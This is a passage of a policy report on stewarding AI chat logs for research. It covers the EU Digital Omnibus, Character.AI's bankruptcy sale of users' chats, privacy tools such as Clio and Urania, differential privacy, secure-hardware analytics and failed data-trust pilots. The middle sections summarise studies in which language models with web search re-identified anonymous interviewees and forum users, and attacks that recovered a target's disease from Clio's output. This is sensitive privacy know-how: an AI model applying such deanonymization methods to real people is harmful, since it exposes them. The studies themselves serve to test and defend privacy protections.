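The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in November and known as the Digital Omnibus, would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a lighter version of its rules into another law. Intermediaries must currently notify the authorities before they operate. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the proposal would make registration voluntary, and only registered providers could use the EU label. The Commission presents this as a saving for smaller businesses. EDRi (2026),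 a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the package would weaken the safeguards on both kinds of organisation and shift control towards the companies that hold data. If registration becomes voluntary, a steward with close ties to a developer could presumably escape the neutrality rules by forgoing the label.

Neither the Parliament nor the member states have accepted the text unchanged. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that two parliamentary committees published a joint draft in June 2026 that added new rules on intermediation. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, and according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they will now negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission. The existing Act stays in force until a new law replaces it.

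### The forms under pressure

The table compares how a steward with each legal form would cope if a developer stopped supplying data, demanded a veto over publication, offered to pay most of the steward's budget, or became insolvent.

| Form | The developer stops supplying | It demands a veto over publication | It offers most of the budget | It becomes insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that holds copies or a contract | The trustees keep old copies, and can sue only if a contract requires supply | The trustees must refuse unless they can justify it as good for the beneficiaries or purpose | The trustees may accept, but their duties stay the same | Copies normally stay in the trust, but new deliveries may end |
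| Trust over users' rights | The trustees can still request members' chats under privacy law | The developer has less to bargain with, because the law already obliges it to supply | The trustees may accept, but their duties stay the same | Members keep their legal rights against whoever takes over the data |
| Charity or non-profit company | It keeps old copies, and can sue only under a contract | The directors may agree, unless the constitution forbids it | It may accept, since an asset lock does not limit donations | It keeps the copies it owns, but new deliveries may end |
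| Cooperative | As for a charity, though members can also request their own chats | The board may agree, but members can vote it out | The donor gains no votes, but may gain influence | It keeps the copies it owns, but new deliveries may end |
| Contract with an access committee | The signatory can sue until the contract ends | The existing terms decide, but the developer can ask for a veto at renewal | The committee often has no other source of money | The developer may escape the contract and leave a claim for damages |
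| Statutory body | It can order supply if the statute gives it that power | It must refuse if the statute requires publication | A levy makes the offer unnecessary | The duty can pass to the buyer if the statute covers whoever runs the service |
| EU-registered steward | Registration gives no right to data | Registration does not settle the matter | An altruism organisation must stay legally independent, but may take donations | The Act plans for the steward's insolvency, not the developer's |

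When a developer stops supplying data, only the users' trust and the statutory body have a remedy that does not depend on the developer's agreement, and both remedies come from legislation. The other forms determine who owns the copies already supplied, which may still be valuable for historical research but are useless for monitoring later models.

Trustees' duties make the most difference when a developer wants a veto over publication. A director of a non-profit can reasonably decide that censored data are better than none, whereas trustees would have to defend that decision in court if a beneficiary challenged it. They might succeed if the alternative was to lose the data. A deed or constitution that forbids any veto is a better defence than anyone's judgement, because the steward's negotiators can then truthfully tell the developer that they have no power to agree to one.

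No legal form prevents a steward from depending on a single donor. Founders could limit any one developer's share of the budget or insist on several years of funding in advance, but neither measure helps much if nobody else is willing to pay.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, putting the question of insolvency before a court. It filed under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, which lets a business keep running while it reorganises or sells itself. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets free of all claims, as far as the law allows.

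The assets included private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the assets also included IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Some people had told "therapist" characters about self-harm or eating disorders.

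On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been set up the day before. Their contract, described in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), set a price of $10 million. It required a court order that let the chats move without asking users again and placed no obligation on the buyer that it had not accepted. Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy and consent lapsed on the day the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments for afterwards.

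The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the chats without telling anyone. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) adds that bidders had received information about safety failures that the company had not given to the court. The coalition wanted the court to reject the terms, exclude children's chats and other sensitive data, and attach conditions to any sale. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the coalition objected separately to a licence for Disney.

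Character.AI had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Under US bankruptcy law, a court can still approve the sale of personal information that a company promised not to transfer, but it must first hear from a consumer privacy ombudsman, and it cannot approve the sale if someone shows that it would break other laws. This is why the attorneys general relied so heavily on state consumer law and on the federal rule that protects children under 13. An ombudsman was appointed on 18 November, less than two weeks before the auction, according to the court filings listed in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026).

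The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge accepted the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for its licence and certain legal claims. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that it was selling to a data buyer. Chats will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, but the buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or the data attached to them. As of 5 December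 2026, the court had not approved either sale. The hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close both deals around the end of the month.

The exclusion of minors may only partly meet one of the coalition's demands. The coalition's filing also covered chats that people wrote as minors, but the company's wording may not protect someone who has since turned 18. The exclusion also does not address the AI models, which are part of the sale. Jones notes that Character.AI trains its models on users' conversations, and that deleting a chat does not remove what a model has learned from it. In earlier cases, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, ordered companies to destroy models they had built with improperly obtained data.

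The company's announcement called the buyer Character.AI's next "steward". The buyer would own the data for its own benefit, so it would be a steward only in the loosest sense.

If a real steward had held a copy of the chats before October, that copy would normally have stayed out of the auction, because a bankrupt company can sell only what it owns. Creditors might have challenged a recent handover if the company had given away something valuable while already failing. Researchers could have gone on studying how the characters treated teenagers. But Character.AI would still have had its own copy to sell, so the steward would not have protected any user from the sale.

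A steward with only query access would have been in a weaker position, because its access would have depended on a contract. A company in Chapter 11 can ask the court for permission to reject contracts that both sides still have to perform. If the court agreed, the steward would have had an unsecured claim for damages. The buyer could have taken over the contract, but the terms that Smirks and Pangs signed in November would not have required it to.

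### Duties that need a contract or a law

A trust deed binds trustees, and a cooperative's rules bind its members. Neither binds a developer that has not agreed to it. However carefully the founders design a steward, they cannot use its legal form to make a developer:

- keep its logs long enough for anyone to examine them;
- hand over the logs, including the model's answers and the version that produced them;
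- supply every conversation, or let the steward draw its own random sample;
- let someone check the steward's copy against the live system;
- carry on supplying after a critical finding.

A contract can create all of these duties if the developer will sign it, but US law gives developers little reason to sign. Houser and Bagby describe the general federal duties of large technology companies as taking reasonable security measures, keeping to their own terms and privacy policies, and avoiding unfair or deceptive practices. They list no duty to share data in the public interest. A large customer, such as a government, could give a developer a reason to sign by buying its AI only if it supplies data to a steward. The developer would then risk losing the sale if it refused.

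Legislation can bind every developer and any company that later buys the service. It can also remove an obstacle for developers that are willing to share, because privacy law requires a legal ground for passing on people's chats and a statutory duty can provide one. In the EU, however, EDRi warns that the Digital Omnibus would narrow public bodies' access to data that companies hold.

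## Experiments on analysing chat logs without exposing users

A steward has to learn from people's chats without exposing who wrote them. Removing names is not enough. In August 2006, the internet company AOL released about twenty million search queries for research. More than 650,000 people had typed them over three months. AOL had replaced usernames with numbers, but all of a person's searches had the same number, and people tend to search for their own town, relatives and ailments. Reporters at The New York Times soon traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. AOL took the file down within three days, but others had already copied it, and it is still available online.

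### Identifying people from their chats

Chats are probably harder to clean than searches, because people write more and paste in whole documents. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, by Tran, Lu and colleagues, reviews earlier studies that found email addresses, passport numbers, health conditions and locations in WildChat and other public chat collections. ShareGPT, an open collection of ChatGPT conversations, was withdrawn because it contained users' social security numbers.

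Language models can strip out such details, but not reliably. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) told several models to summarise 100 invented medical chats without including identifying information. Claude Haiku 3 left the patient's age in 22% of its summaries and the gender in 53%. A small Qwen model left them in 44% and 63%. These are small, fairly old models, and newer ones may do better.

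Even a transcript without names can identify its author. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews that its AI had conducted with 1,250 professionals about their work. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), language models with web search linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications, and in some cases to a single person. Scientists who describe their own research are unusually easy to find, so this rate can't be generalised to ordinary users.

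In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues also re-identified some of the interviewees. They then tested their approach on forum accounts for which they knew the correct match, for example by matching users of Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles. In their best result, the method found 68% of the true matches, and nine in ten of its guesses were correct. The best older method found almost none. The Hacker News users had mentioned their other profiles themselves, so people who try to hide may be harder to match. Still, the work would have taken a human investigator hours per person. AOL's users were partly protected because few reporters would spend that long on a stranger, and this protection is disappearing.

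### How Clio works

Suppose someone asks Claude to help write to a landlord about mould, and Anthropic later analyses the chat with Clio, the clustering tool it now calls Anthropic Insights. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe it, the system works as follows:

1. A model reads the chat and answers a set question, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to omit private details, so the answer might be "draft a complaint to a landlord".
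2. Software turns that answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the answers into clusters.
3. Clio drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. This is a frequency threshold, like the one Google applies to the search data it shares with rivals.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
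5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
6. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can go from "writing assistance" down to letters about mould.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so cost is unlikely to be what stops a steward from using this method.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Artificial chats probably have clearer topics than real ones. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude conversations span several topics, but Clio assigns each conversation to only one cluster.

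The bigger problem for a safety auditor is that Anthropic validated Clio only on topics, not on questions about how Claude behaved or how the user felt. Anthropic warns that Claude tends to overstate problems when it labels them, so a correct answer given without hedging may be labelled "overconfidence". Claude will also find a fault in every conversation if the question requires it to name one. Anthropic therefore advises against using the open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends questions with fixed answers, including one for "nothing notable".

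Clio is also poor at finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic used this method to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Outside researchers get only the version with the protections on.

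### Tests of Clio's privacy

An internal audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in Clio's final clusters. In 2026 Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from the clusters it was about to publish. The team identified nobody, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will protect people better but also hide a larger number of rare events.

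Annamalai and colleagues don't think this settles the matter. They built their own copy of Clio and gave it 1,000 public chats plus an invented medical chat about a target person. An attacker who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and who could add chats to the data, tried to learn the target's disease. When Claude models ran the system, the attacker succeeded for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for someone guessing from the same facts without seeing Clio's output. An attacker who answered only when sure named a disease for 17% of targets and was always right.

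The risk fell as the dataset grew. In tests where the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version worked on 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. These tests did not include Clio's final check, but Annamalai and colleagues tested automated checking separately and found that it missed major leaks.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, partly because it publishes the sampling dates only after a study ends. Random sampling is a good defence too. If Anthropic draws one conversation in a thousand, any particular chat has a 99.9% chance of not being in the study at all. But an auditor who needs the full logs, to look for coordinated misuse for example, would lose that protection. Annamalai and colleagues add that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn about a study's design in advance. (Kairouz works at Google and helped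 develop a competing system, Urania.)

Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic on every step before the clusters appear, because Anthropic runs Clio itself. It has published the clusters from its 2026 pilot, so anyone can reanalyse the categories, but nobody outside the company can check whether the sample was random or whether a label fits the conversations under it. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats, but according to Anthropic, some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

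### Differential privacy and rare harms

Clio's protections depend on language models following instructions. Differential privacy instead adds random noise to the results, and its guarantee holds whatever an attacker already knows. An analysis M is differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

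Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values giving more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with your data as without them. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that you were in the data could become at most 73% sure after seeing the result.

For a simple count, the usual method is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the most that one person can add to the count, divided by ε. Suppose a steward counts conversations about a topic, includes at most 10 from each user, and sets ε to 1. The noise then has a scale of 10, so the published count is off by 10 on average and by less than 30 in 95% of cases.

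An error of 30 is negligible when the true count is 20,000, at only 0.15%. If the true count is 12, the published figure could easily be anywhere from −18 to 42. It would have a 15% chance of being negative, and a harm that never happened would have the same chance of appearing as 12 or more cases.

Noise can also hide the effect of a model update. In the earlier example, failures rose from about 25 to 50 in samples of 250,000 conversations. If the steward adds noise of scale 10 to both counts, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 22, so the researcher can no longer tell whether the update caused the increase.

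One solution is to count over the full logs, because the noise does not grow with the number of conversations. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would produce 120,000 cases in 1.2 billion, so an error of 30 would be trivial. The classifier would be a much bigger source of error at that scale, since wrongly flagging one conversation in a thousand would add 1.2 million false cases. Noise still makes a count unreadable when there are few cases, even if the harm is common within a small group.

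The steward could also count affected people instead of conversations. Each person would then add at most one to the total, and the noise would have a scale of 1. A true count of 12 people would usually be reported as between 9 and 15, which is accurate enough for many purposes. The count would not show how often each person was affected, but the cap of 10 conversations already hides much of that information for heavy users.

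Epsilon also works as a budget, because the values for separate questions about the same people add up. If 20 questions share a total ε of 1 equally, the noise on each answer is 20 times larger, and a count of 12 people is unreadable again. Whoever divides the budget therefore decides which questions get useful answers. Without refusing any request, a developer that controlled the budget could use most of it for product research and leave auditors with answers too noisy to use.

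### What Urania loses

Noise is easy to add to a number but not to a written summary. Facebook could add it to the counts in a dataset for academics, but Clio's output is text. In *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers avoid this problem by withholding the conversations from the model that writes the summaries. Their system first groups the chats with a differentially private version of k-means and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a second model writes the summary from the top keywords alone, so it never receives a name or rare illness mentioned in one person's chat.

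Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats and measured how many of the topics from a simplified copy of Clio it also found. The table shows the sum of the ε values they used for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

| Total ε | Share of topics recovered |
|---|---|
| No privacy limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest. The researchers suspect that the private clustering systematically loses certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which. An auditor would need to know, because unusual conversations seem likely to disappear first.

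Even the strictest setting gives a fairly weak formal guarantee. With ε at 5, a result can be up to 148 times as likely with a given conversation in the data as without it. This is a worst-case limit, and actual leaks may be far smaller. The guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, so someone who has hundreds of chats about the same illness gets much less protection.

Language models preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones 62–70% of the time, but both sets scored poorly when a model rated them separately, averaging below 1.4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

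Google has since used Urania on real conversations with a much stricter privacy limit. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg et al., 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images. The total ε was at most 0.04, so adding or removing one conversation could make any result only about 4% more likely. The study still produced roughly 800 clusters, so a strong privacy guarantee can leave plenty of detail when the dataset is large.

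The study by Tucker-Ray and colleagues is less useful as a model for safety monitoring. They kept five kinds of use, such as marketing and education. From the recreational conversations they kept only clusters that matched known social media trends, and they dropped every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations. The study therefore could not have shown how often people tried to make fake nude images of someone they knew, even with less noise.

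### Analysis inside secure hardware

Differential privacy protects the published results, but someone still has to hold the raw chats. Google has tried to remove that need with trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to inspect. The hardware also signs a statement of which program is running, a process called attestation.

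*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google applies this to Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes speech. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. A key service, which also runs in secure hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. A language model sorts the transcript into a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting. The system counts the transcripts in each category, applies differential privacy, and releases only the noisy totals to Google.

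Lagzdin and Ramage say in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025) that the transcripts come from users who turned on a setting to help improve the app. They report an ε of 1 for each user. But Cheu and colleagues' system counts each upload separately, so that guarantee holds for a user only if their phone uploads once.

Cheu and colleagues do not compare the results with those of an unprotected analysis, so the total loss of quality is unclear, but some of its sources are known. The system can set its own cap on how much each upload contributes. It aims for the 83rd percentile, so about one upload in six may lose some of its data, and it has to reserve part of the dataset to choose the cap.

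The model is also small. Tandon reported in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* in June 2026 that Google's production system ran only on ordinary processors, with a model of 4 billion parameters and up to about 100,000 inputs per batch. At that batch size, 1.2 billion conversations would take about 12,000 batches. Speed and memory limits make models above 20 billion parameters difficult to use, although Google is working on secure versions that run on faster chips. A small model may be good enough to recognise a reminder, but deciding whether a chatbot encouraged someone's delusion is much harder.

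### The LinkedIn and Dailymotion pilots

None of these Google studies let an outsider choose the questions. The Christchurch Call tried allowing this with social media companies. It is an international effort against terrorist content online that began after the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. One of its projects studies whether recommendation algorithms help to radicalise people, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025).

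In the first phase, outside researchers examined the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* describes the two tools they used. PySyft, which OpenMined develops, let them query data that stayed with the company, and OpenDP added differential privacy to the answers. OpenDP reports that LinkedIn made available about 70 million rows of data on what its algorithm had shown users.

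The pilot shows that query access can work on data from a live product. But a collection of chats is much harder to query than a table of recommendations, whose rows a researcher can count directly. With chats, a model has to read and label each conversation before the researcher can count anything.

LinkedIn also kept a good deal of control in the pilot, since it supplied the dataset that the researchers could query. Funding is another possible source of influence. OpenMined says that Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, pledged $500,000 for research in the project, though the pledge is not evidence that Microsoft influenced the findings.

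### What outsiders can verify

Google publishes the source code for its secure system and records the approved programs in a public log. Outsiders can therefore check much of what it promises about privacy, but they are much less able to check whether the results are right.

| What an auditor would want to know | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|
| Which programs could decrypt the data | Yes, if the hardware is sound |
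| Which privacy settings the programs applied | Yes, if the hardware is sound |
| Which question the model answered about each record | Not from the policy attached to the data |
| Whether the inputs came from real users | No, because someone could add fake ones |
| Whether information leaked through timing or memory patterns | No |
| Whether Google deleted the data on time | No |
| Whether the logs were complete | No |

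Cheu and colleagues leave the model's exact task out of the policy because the privacy guarantee holds whatever the model does. That is sensible for protecting users, but an auditor also needs to know that nobody changed the task between two releases. A steward could require the policy to include the prompt and the model version.

Completeness is harder, because the developer can run exactly the program the auditor approved and still give it only the conversations it chooses. Recorder partly avoids this problem because phones upload the transcripts themselves, but with a chatbot, the developer's own servers write the log.

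If the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a steward can later detect any change to that log. But the steward couldn't use the fingerprint to detect a conversation that the developer left out before making it. A later chat export might omit the same conversation. The app would therefore have to give users a receipt at the time of the conversation, which they could check against the steward's copy.

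If a developer left out 1% of conversations, checking 300 randomly chosen receipts would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing conversation. If it left out only the most damaging 1 in 100,000, the same chance would require checking 300,000 receipts, and some of the people who had the omitted conversations would have to be willing to take part.

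## Data trust pilots in Canada and the United Kingdom

Receipts and private counting methods need an institution to use them. Several well-funded attempts to set up a data trust in Canada and Britain ended before the trust received any data. The largest was in Toronto, where a sister company of Google designed a trust to supervise the company's own sensors. By contrast, ICES, an Ontario health research institute, has operated since 1992 and holds coded records on almost everyone in the province, though it is not called a trust.

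### Sidewalk Labs' plan for Toronto

In March 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a non-profit corporation created by the Canadian, Ontario and Toronto governments, asked for proposals to develop Quayside, 12 acres of the city's port lands. It chose Sidewalk Labs, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Sidewalk Labs wanted to build a neighbourhood with sensors throughout, and it helped pay for the planning under Waterfront Toronto's *Plan Development Agreement (as amended)* (2020).

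Sidewalk Labs published its plan in June 2019. The chapter on data, *Digital Innovation*, proposed an Urban Data Trust that would approve or refuse any data collection in the area's public spaces. Critics of an earlier version, the Civic Data Trust, had asked who its trustees and beneficiaries were. Sidewalk Labs replied that it did not mean a trust in the legal sense. The body would be a non-profit organisation that worked through contracts, and might later become a public agency.

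The trust's board would have five members: one expert in data governance, privacy or intellectual property, and one representative each from the community, the public sector, universities and Canadian business. A chief data officer would run the trust from day to day. Anyone who wanted to install a traffic camera or a pedestrian counter would first submit an assessment of its purpose, benefits and risks. If the trust approved the application, the applicant would sign a contract and pay a fee towards the trust's costs. The trust could sue an applicant who broke the contract, and might also have the right to enter the property and remove the sensors.

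The trust would have collected fees from many applicants instead of a grant from one, and its board members would have served staggered terms. Both measures would have limited Sidewalk Labs' influence. But the company had drafted the initial guidelines and suggested that the trust learn its job on the company's own projects. Sidewalk Labs would presumably also have been the main applicant in the early years, and so the main source of fees. The Centre for Free Expression (2019), a Canadian research and advocacy group, objected that a vendor was proposing the rules for its own business, which made the trust look less than independent.

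### What the trust would have covered

The trust would have governed only "urban data", a category that Sidewalk Labs invented for information gathered in physical places, such as streets, shops or the lobbies of blocks of flats, where it is hard to ask people for consent. It would not have governed "transaction data", which people give directly to a service, for example through an app. A ride-hailing company would have needed permission for the cameras on its cars, but not for its records of who travelled where.

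Sidewalk Labs argued that privacy law already covered transaction data and that such data had no particular link to a place. It promised to apply the guidelines to its own apps anyway. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario was not convinced. The commissioner's letter to Waterfront Toronto, *Sidewalk Labs’ Proposal* (2019), gave the example of a planned app for finding and paying for transport. The app could have built up a complete picture of a person's movements, yet it would probably have been outside the trust's remit.

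A chatbot conversation would also have been transaction data, because the user types it into a company's service. An AI steward that copied Sidewalk Labs' definition would have no authority over the records it was set up to study.

The definition was too broad in other ways. Scassa (2020), in *Designing Data Governance for Data Sharing*, points out that an environmentalist measuring air quality, a community group counting park visitors and a garage owner putting up security cameras would all have needed the trust's approval, although privacy law already regulated the camera footage. Scassa, a law professor who sat on Waterfront Toronto's digital advisory panel, adds that it was unclear whether the trust would store the data itself or only make collectors publish theirs.

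### How the trust and the project ended

In a September 2019 letter, the commissioner advised Waterfront Toronto not to approve the plan for introducing the trust. The trust's work would have overlapped with that of existing regulators, so it might have approved a project that the commissioner later found illegal. Nobody independent would have reviewed its decisions in the first phase. Applicants could have gone to court, at some expense, but it was unclear whether residents could have done anything, because they would not have been parties to the contracts.

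The commissioner also found it inappropriate that the City of Toronto would need a private non-profit's permission to collect data on its own streets. The city might be legally required to collect some of that data.

When Waterfront Toronto released the plan in June, it said it needed more information to judge whether the data proposals were legal. *Plan Development Agreement Threshold Issues* (2019), its letter to Sidewalk Labs, settled the matter by setting out terms the company had accepted. Sidewalk Labs would drop the trust, stop using the term "urban data" and work within existing Canadian law. Waterfront Toronto would lead on privacy and data governance. The company also agreed not to use the project to lobby for changes in data law without Waterfront Toronto's consent.

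The letter gives few reasons for removing the trust, but lists the removal under a promise that the company would not make the deal depend on new legislation. This explanation fits the trust's planned second phase, as a public agency, better than its first, which needed only contracts. On 31 October, the chair of Waterfront Toronto publicly announced the changes and confirmed that the project would shrink from the 190 acres in the company's plan to the original 12 (Waterfront Toronto, 2019).

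The project continued for another six months without the trust. On 7 May 2020 Sidewalk Labs cancelled the project by email, citing the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. The trust had never opened, so it had received no data.

### Four explanations

Some accounts of the failure explain why the trust was a bad design, and others explain why the whole project collapsed.

Lisa Austin, who holds a chair in law and technology at the University of Toronto, belongs to the first group. According to National Magazine's *Designing data trusts*, she considered the model "incoherent". Sidewalk Labs wanted data to be open by default, partly to answer the charge that it was building a monopoly. It also wanted the trust to review how people collected and used data, because even de-identified data can harm a community. But once data are public, nobody can review what people do with them. Austin and Lie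 (2021) argue in *Data Trusts and the Governance of Smart Environments* that the reasons for reviewing collection and use are also reasons for reviewing disclosure. The plan did allow the trust to restrict access where the public interest required it, which softens the contradiction, but the board would still have had to keep making exceptions to its own default.

Austin and Lie also noticed that neither federal nor provincial privacy law would have covered a private non-profit of this kind. It would therefore have had fewer legal duties than the companies it supervised, even though it was meant to raise standards.

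Scassa blames the way the trust was created. Sidewalk Labs designed it alone and in a hurry, adding to it as objections arrived. The trust was supposed to satisfy local software firms that wanted access to the data and a chance to collect their own, residents who were worried about surveillance, and the many people who wanted the data to stay in Canada. Nobody had first settled who controlled which data, although many people assumed that information from city streets would belong to the city. Scassa would have started with organisations that already held data and had chosen to pool it for a shared purpose, and given each of them a part in writing the rules.

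In a broader account, *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable* (2025), Botero Arcila thinks the project could have made economic sense but lacked a suitable legal framework. Canadian privacy law could not deal with constant data collection in public places. Waterfront Toronto had been set up for an older kind of development and lacked the expertise and authority to make digital policy. It was also at arm's length from the governments that owned it, which seems to have let city officials avoid full political responsibility.

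Legislation could close at least part of the legal gap. By the time Scassa's article appeared in 2020, Ontario had amended its public-sector privacy law so that bodies outside government could manage data from several sources. Sidewalk Labs had avoided relying on legislation because it expected passing a law to take too long.

Alison Paprica, a health policy researcher at the University of Toronto, told National Magazine that the people whose data were at stake had too little involvement at the start. A plan can be legal and still lack what Paprica calls "social licence", meaning acceptance by those people. Sidewalk Labs and Waterfront Toronto held extensive consultations, but by the time residents could comment on the plan, the company had already decided its broad outline.

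Scassa's account seems to best explain why the trust failed, because the other defects in its design follow from the problem it describes. If the participants had first agreed who controlled which data, they would not have needed a new category that exempted apps and included garages. Earlier public involvement might have led to that agreement, though it might also have ended the project sooner. Botero Arcila better explains why Waterfront Toronto could not repair the plan on its own.

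This evidence does not prove that worries about data ended the project. National Magazine reports that even supporters thought these worries were the real reason, but the project had already survived the loss of the data trust, and the company left during the first months of the pandemic.

### The Open Data Institute's three pilots

While Sidewalk Labs was revising its plan, the British government funded three smaller pilots. The Open Data Institute ran them with the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence between December 2018 and 31 March 2019. The UK government's *Digital revolution to use the power of data to combat illegal wildlife* put the investment at more than £700,000. The institute defined a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data", which is broad enough to include a company or a set of contracts.

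The wildlife pilot, with the conservation technology network WILDLABS, covered two possible uses for a trust. One was to pool photographs to train software to recognise illegal animals and animal products, which would help border officers. The other was to pool camera-trap pictures and acoustic sensor recordings so that software could send real-time alerts. The OECD describes the work as an in-depth study with 18 senior people from law enforcement, border agencies, technology companies, governments, science and conservation.

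For the food waste pilot, the institute worked with WRAP, a non-profit that campaigns against waste. They looked at how British companies tracked waste in their supply chains and what stopped the companies from sharing the figures. They also designed legal structures that other countries could copy. Commercial secrecy was a bigger concern than personal privacy because the data would have come from businesses.

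The third pilot was in London, with the Greater London Authority and the Royal Borough of Greenwich. According to the Open Data Institute, it considered data on parking for coaches and electric vehicles, and data from sensors that would monitor and control a communal heating system in a council-owned block of flats. Parking data raises few privacy concerns, but heating data can show when a tenant is at home, so a single trust would have needed quite different rules for the two.

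Involve's *Report on Greater London Authority/Royal Borough of Greenwich data trust pilot* describes a decision-making process for a data trust. Involve, a charity that promotes public participation, based the process on desk research, interviews, workshops with the organisers and one small workshop with members of the public. The design was generic, and no trustees were in place to use it.

None of the three pilots had become a working trust when the programme ended, but the plan was only to produce a design and a recommendation for each within about three months. The pilots tested whether people could describe a trust they might want, but could not test whether companies would keep supplying data after an unwelcome finding or whether anyone would pay for the trust in its fifth year.

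The institute reported "huge demand" for data trusts, according to Pinsent Masons, which advised on two of the pilots. But the demand was to explore the idea, which is a much smaller commitment for an organisation than handing over its data. The institute also found it hard to estimate how much effort a trust would take to build and run, according to UKAuthority, a news site about public-sector technology. Jeni Tennison, the institute's chief executive at the time, asked for funding for the next phase of pilots such as the wildlife one.

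### Trusts that start with the people in the data

Starting in 2021, the Data Trusts Initiative took a different approach. Delacroix and Lawrence, who had proposed the "bottom-up" trust over users' rights, helped lead the initiative, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, funded it. It supported pilots in the Devon fishing town of Brixham, in general practice, and in Born in Scotland, a project to follow children from before birth.

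The general practice pilot responded to a dispute over medical records. In 2021 the government announced that it would collect data from every GP surgery in England for planning and research, and more than a million people opted out of NHS data sharing in one month. The pilot explored whether a trust that answered to patients could offer them another way to contribute their data. Someone who opts out of one scheme may still support medical research and object only to who decides how the data is used. But a trust would still depend on volunteers, who may differ from other patients.

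### How ICES gets and protects its data

Ontario's privacy commissioner, in a letter criticising the Urban Data Trust, mentioned a better model the province already had. Ontario's health privacy law of 2004 lets hospitals, doctors and other holders of medical records pass them to a few "prescribed entities" without asking each patient. One is ICES (originally the Institute for Clinical Evaluative Sciences), a non-profit corporation that studies how well the health system works.

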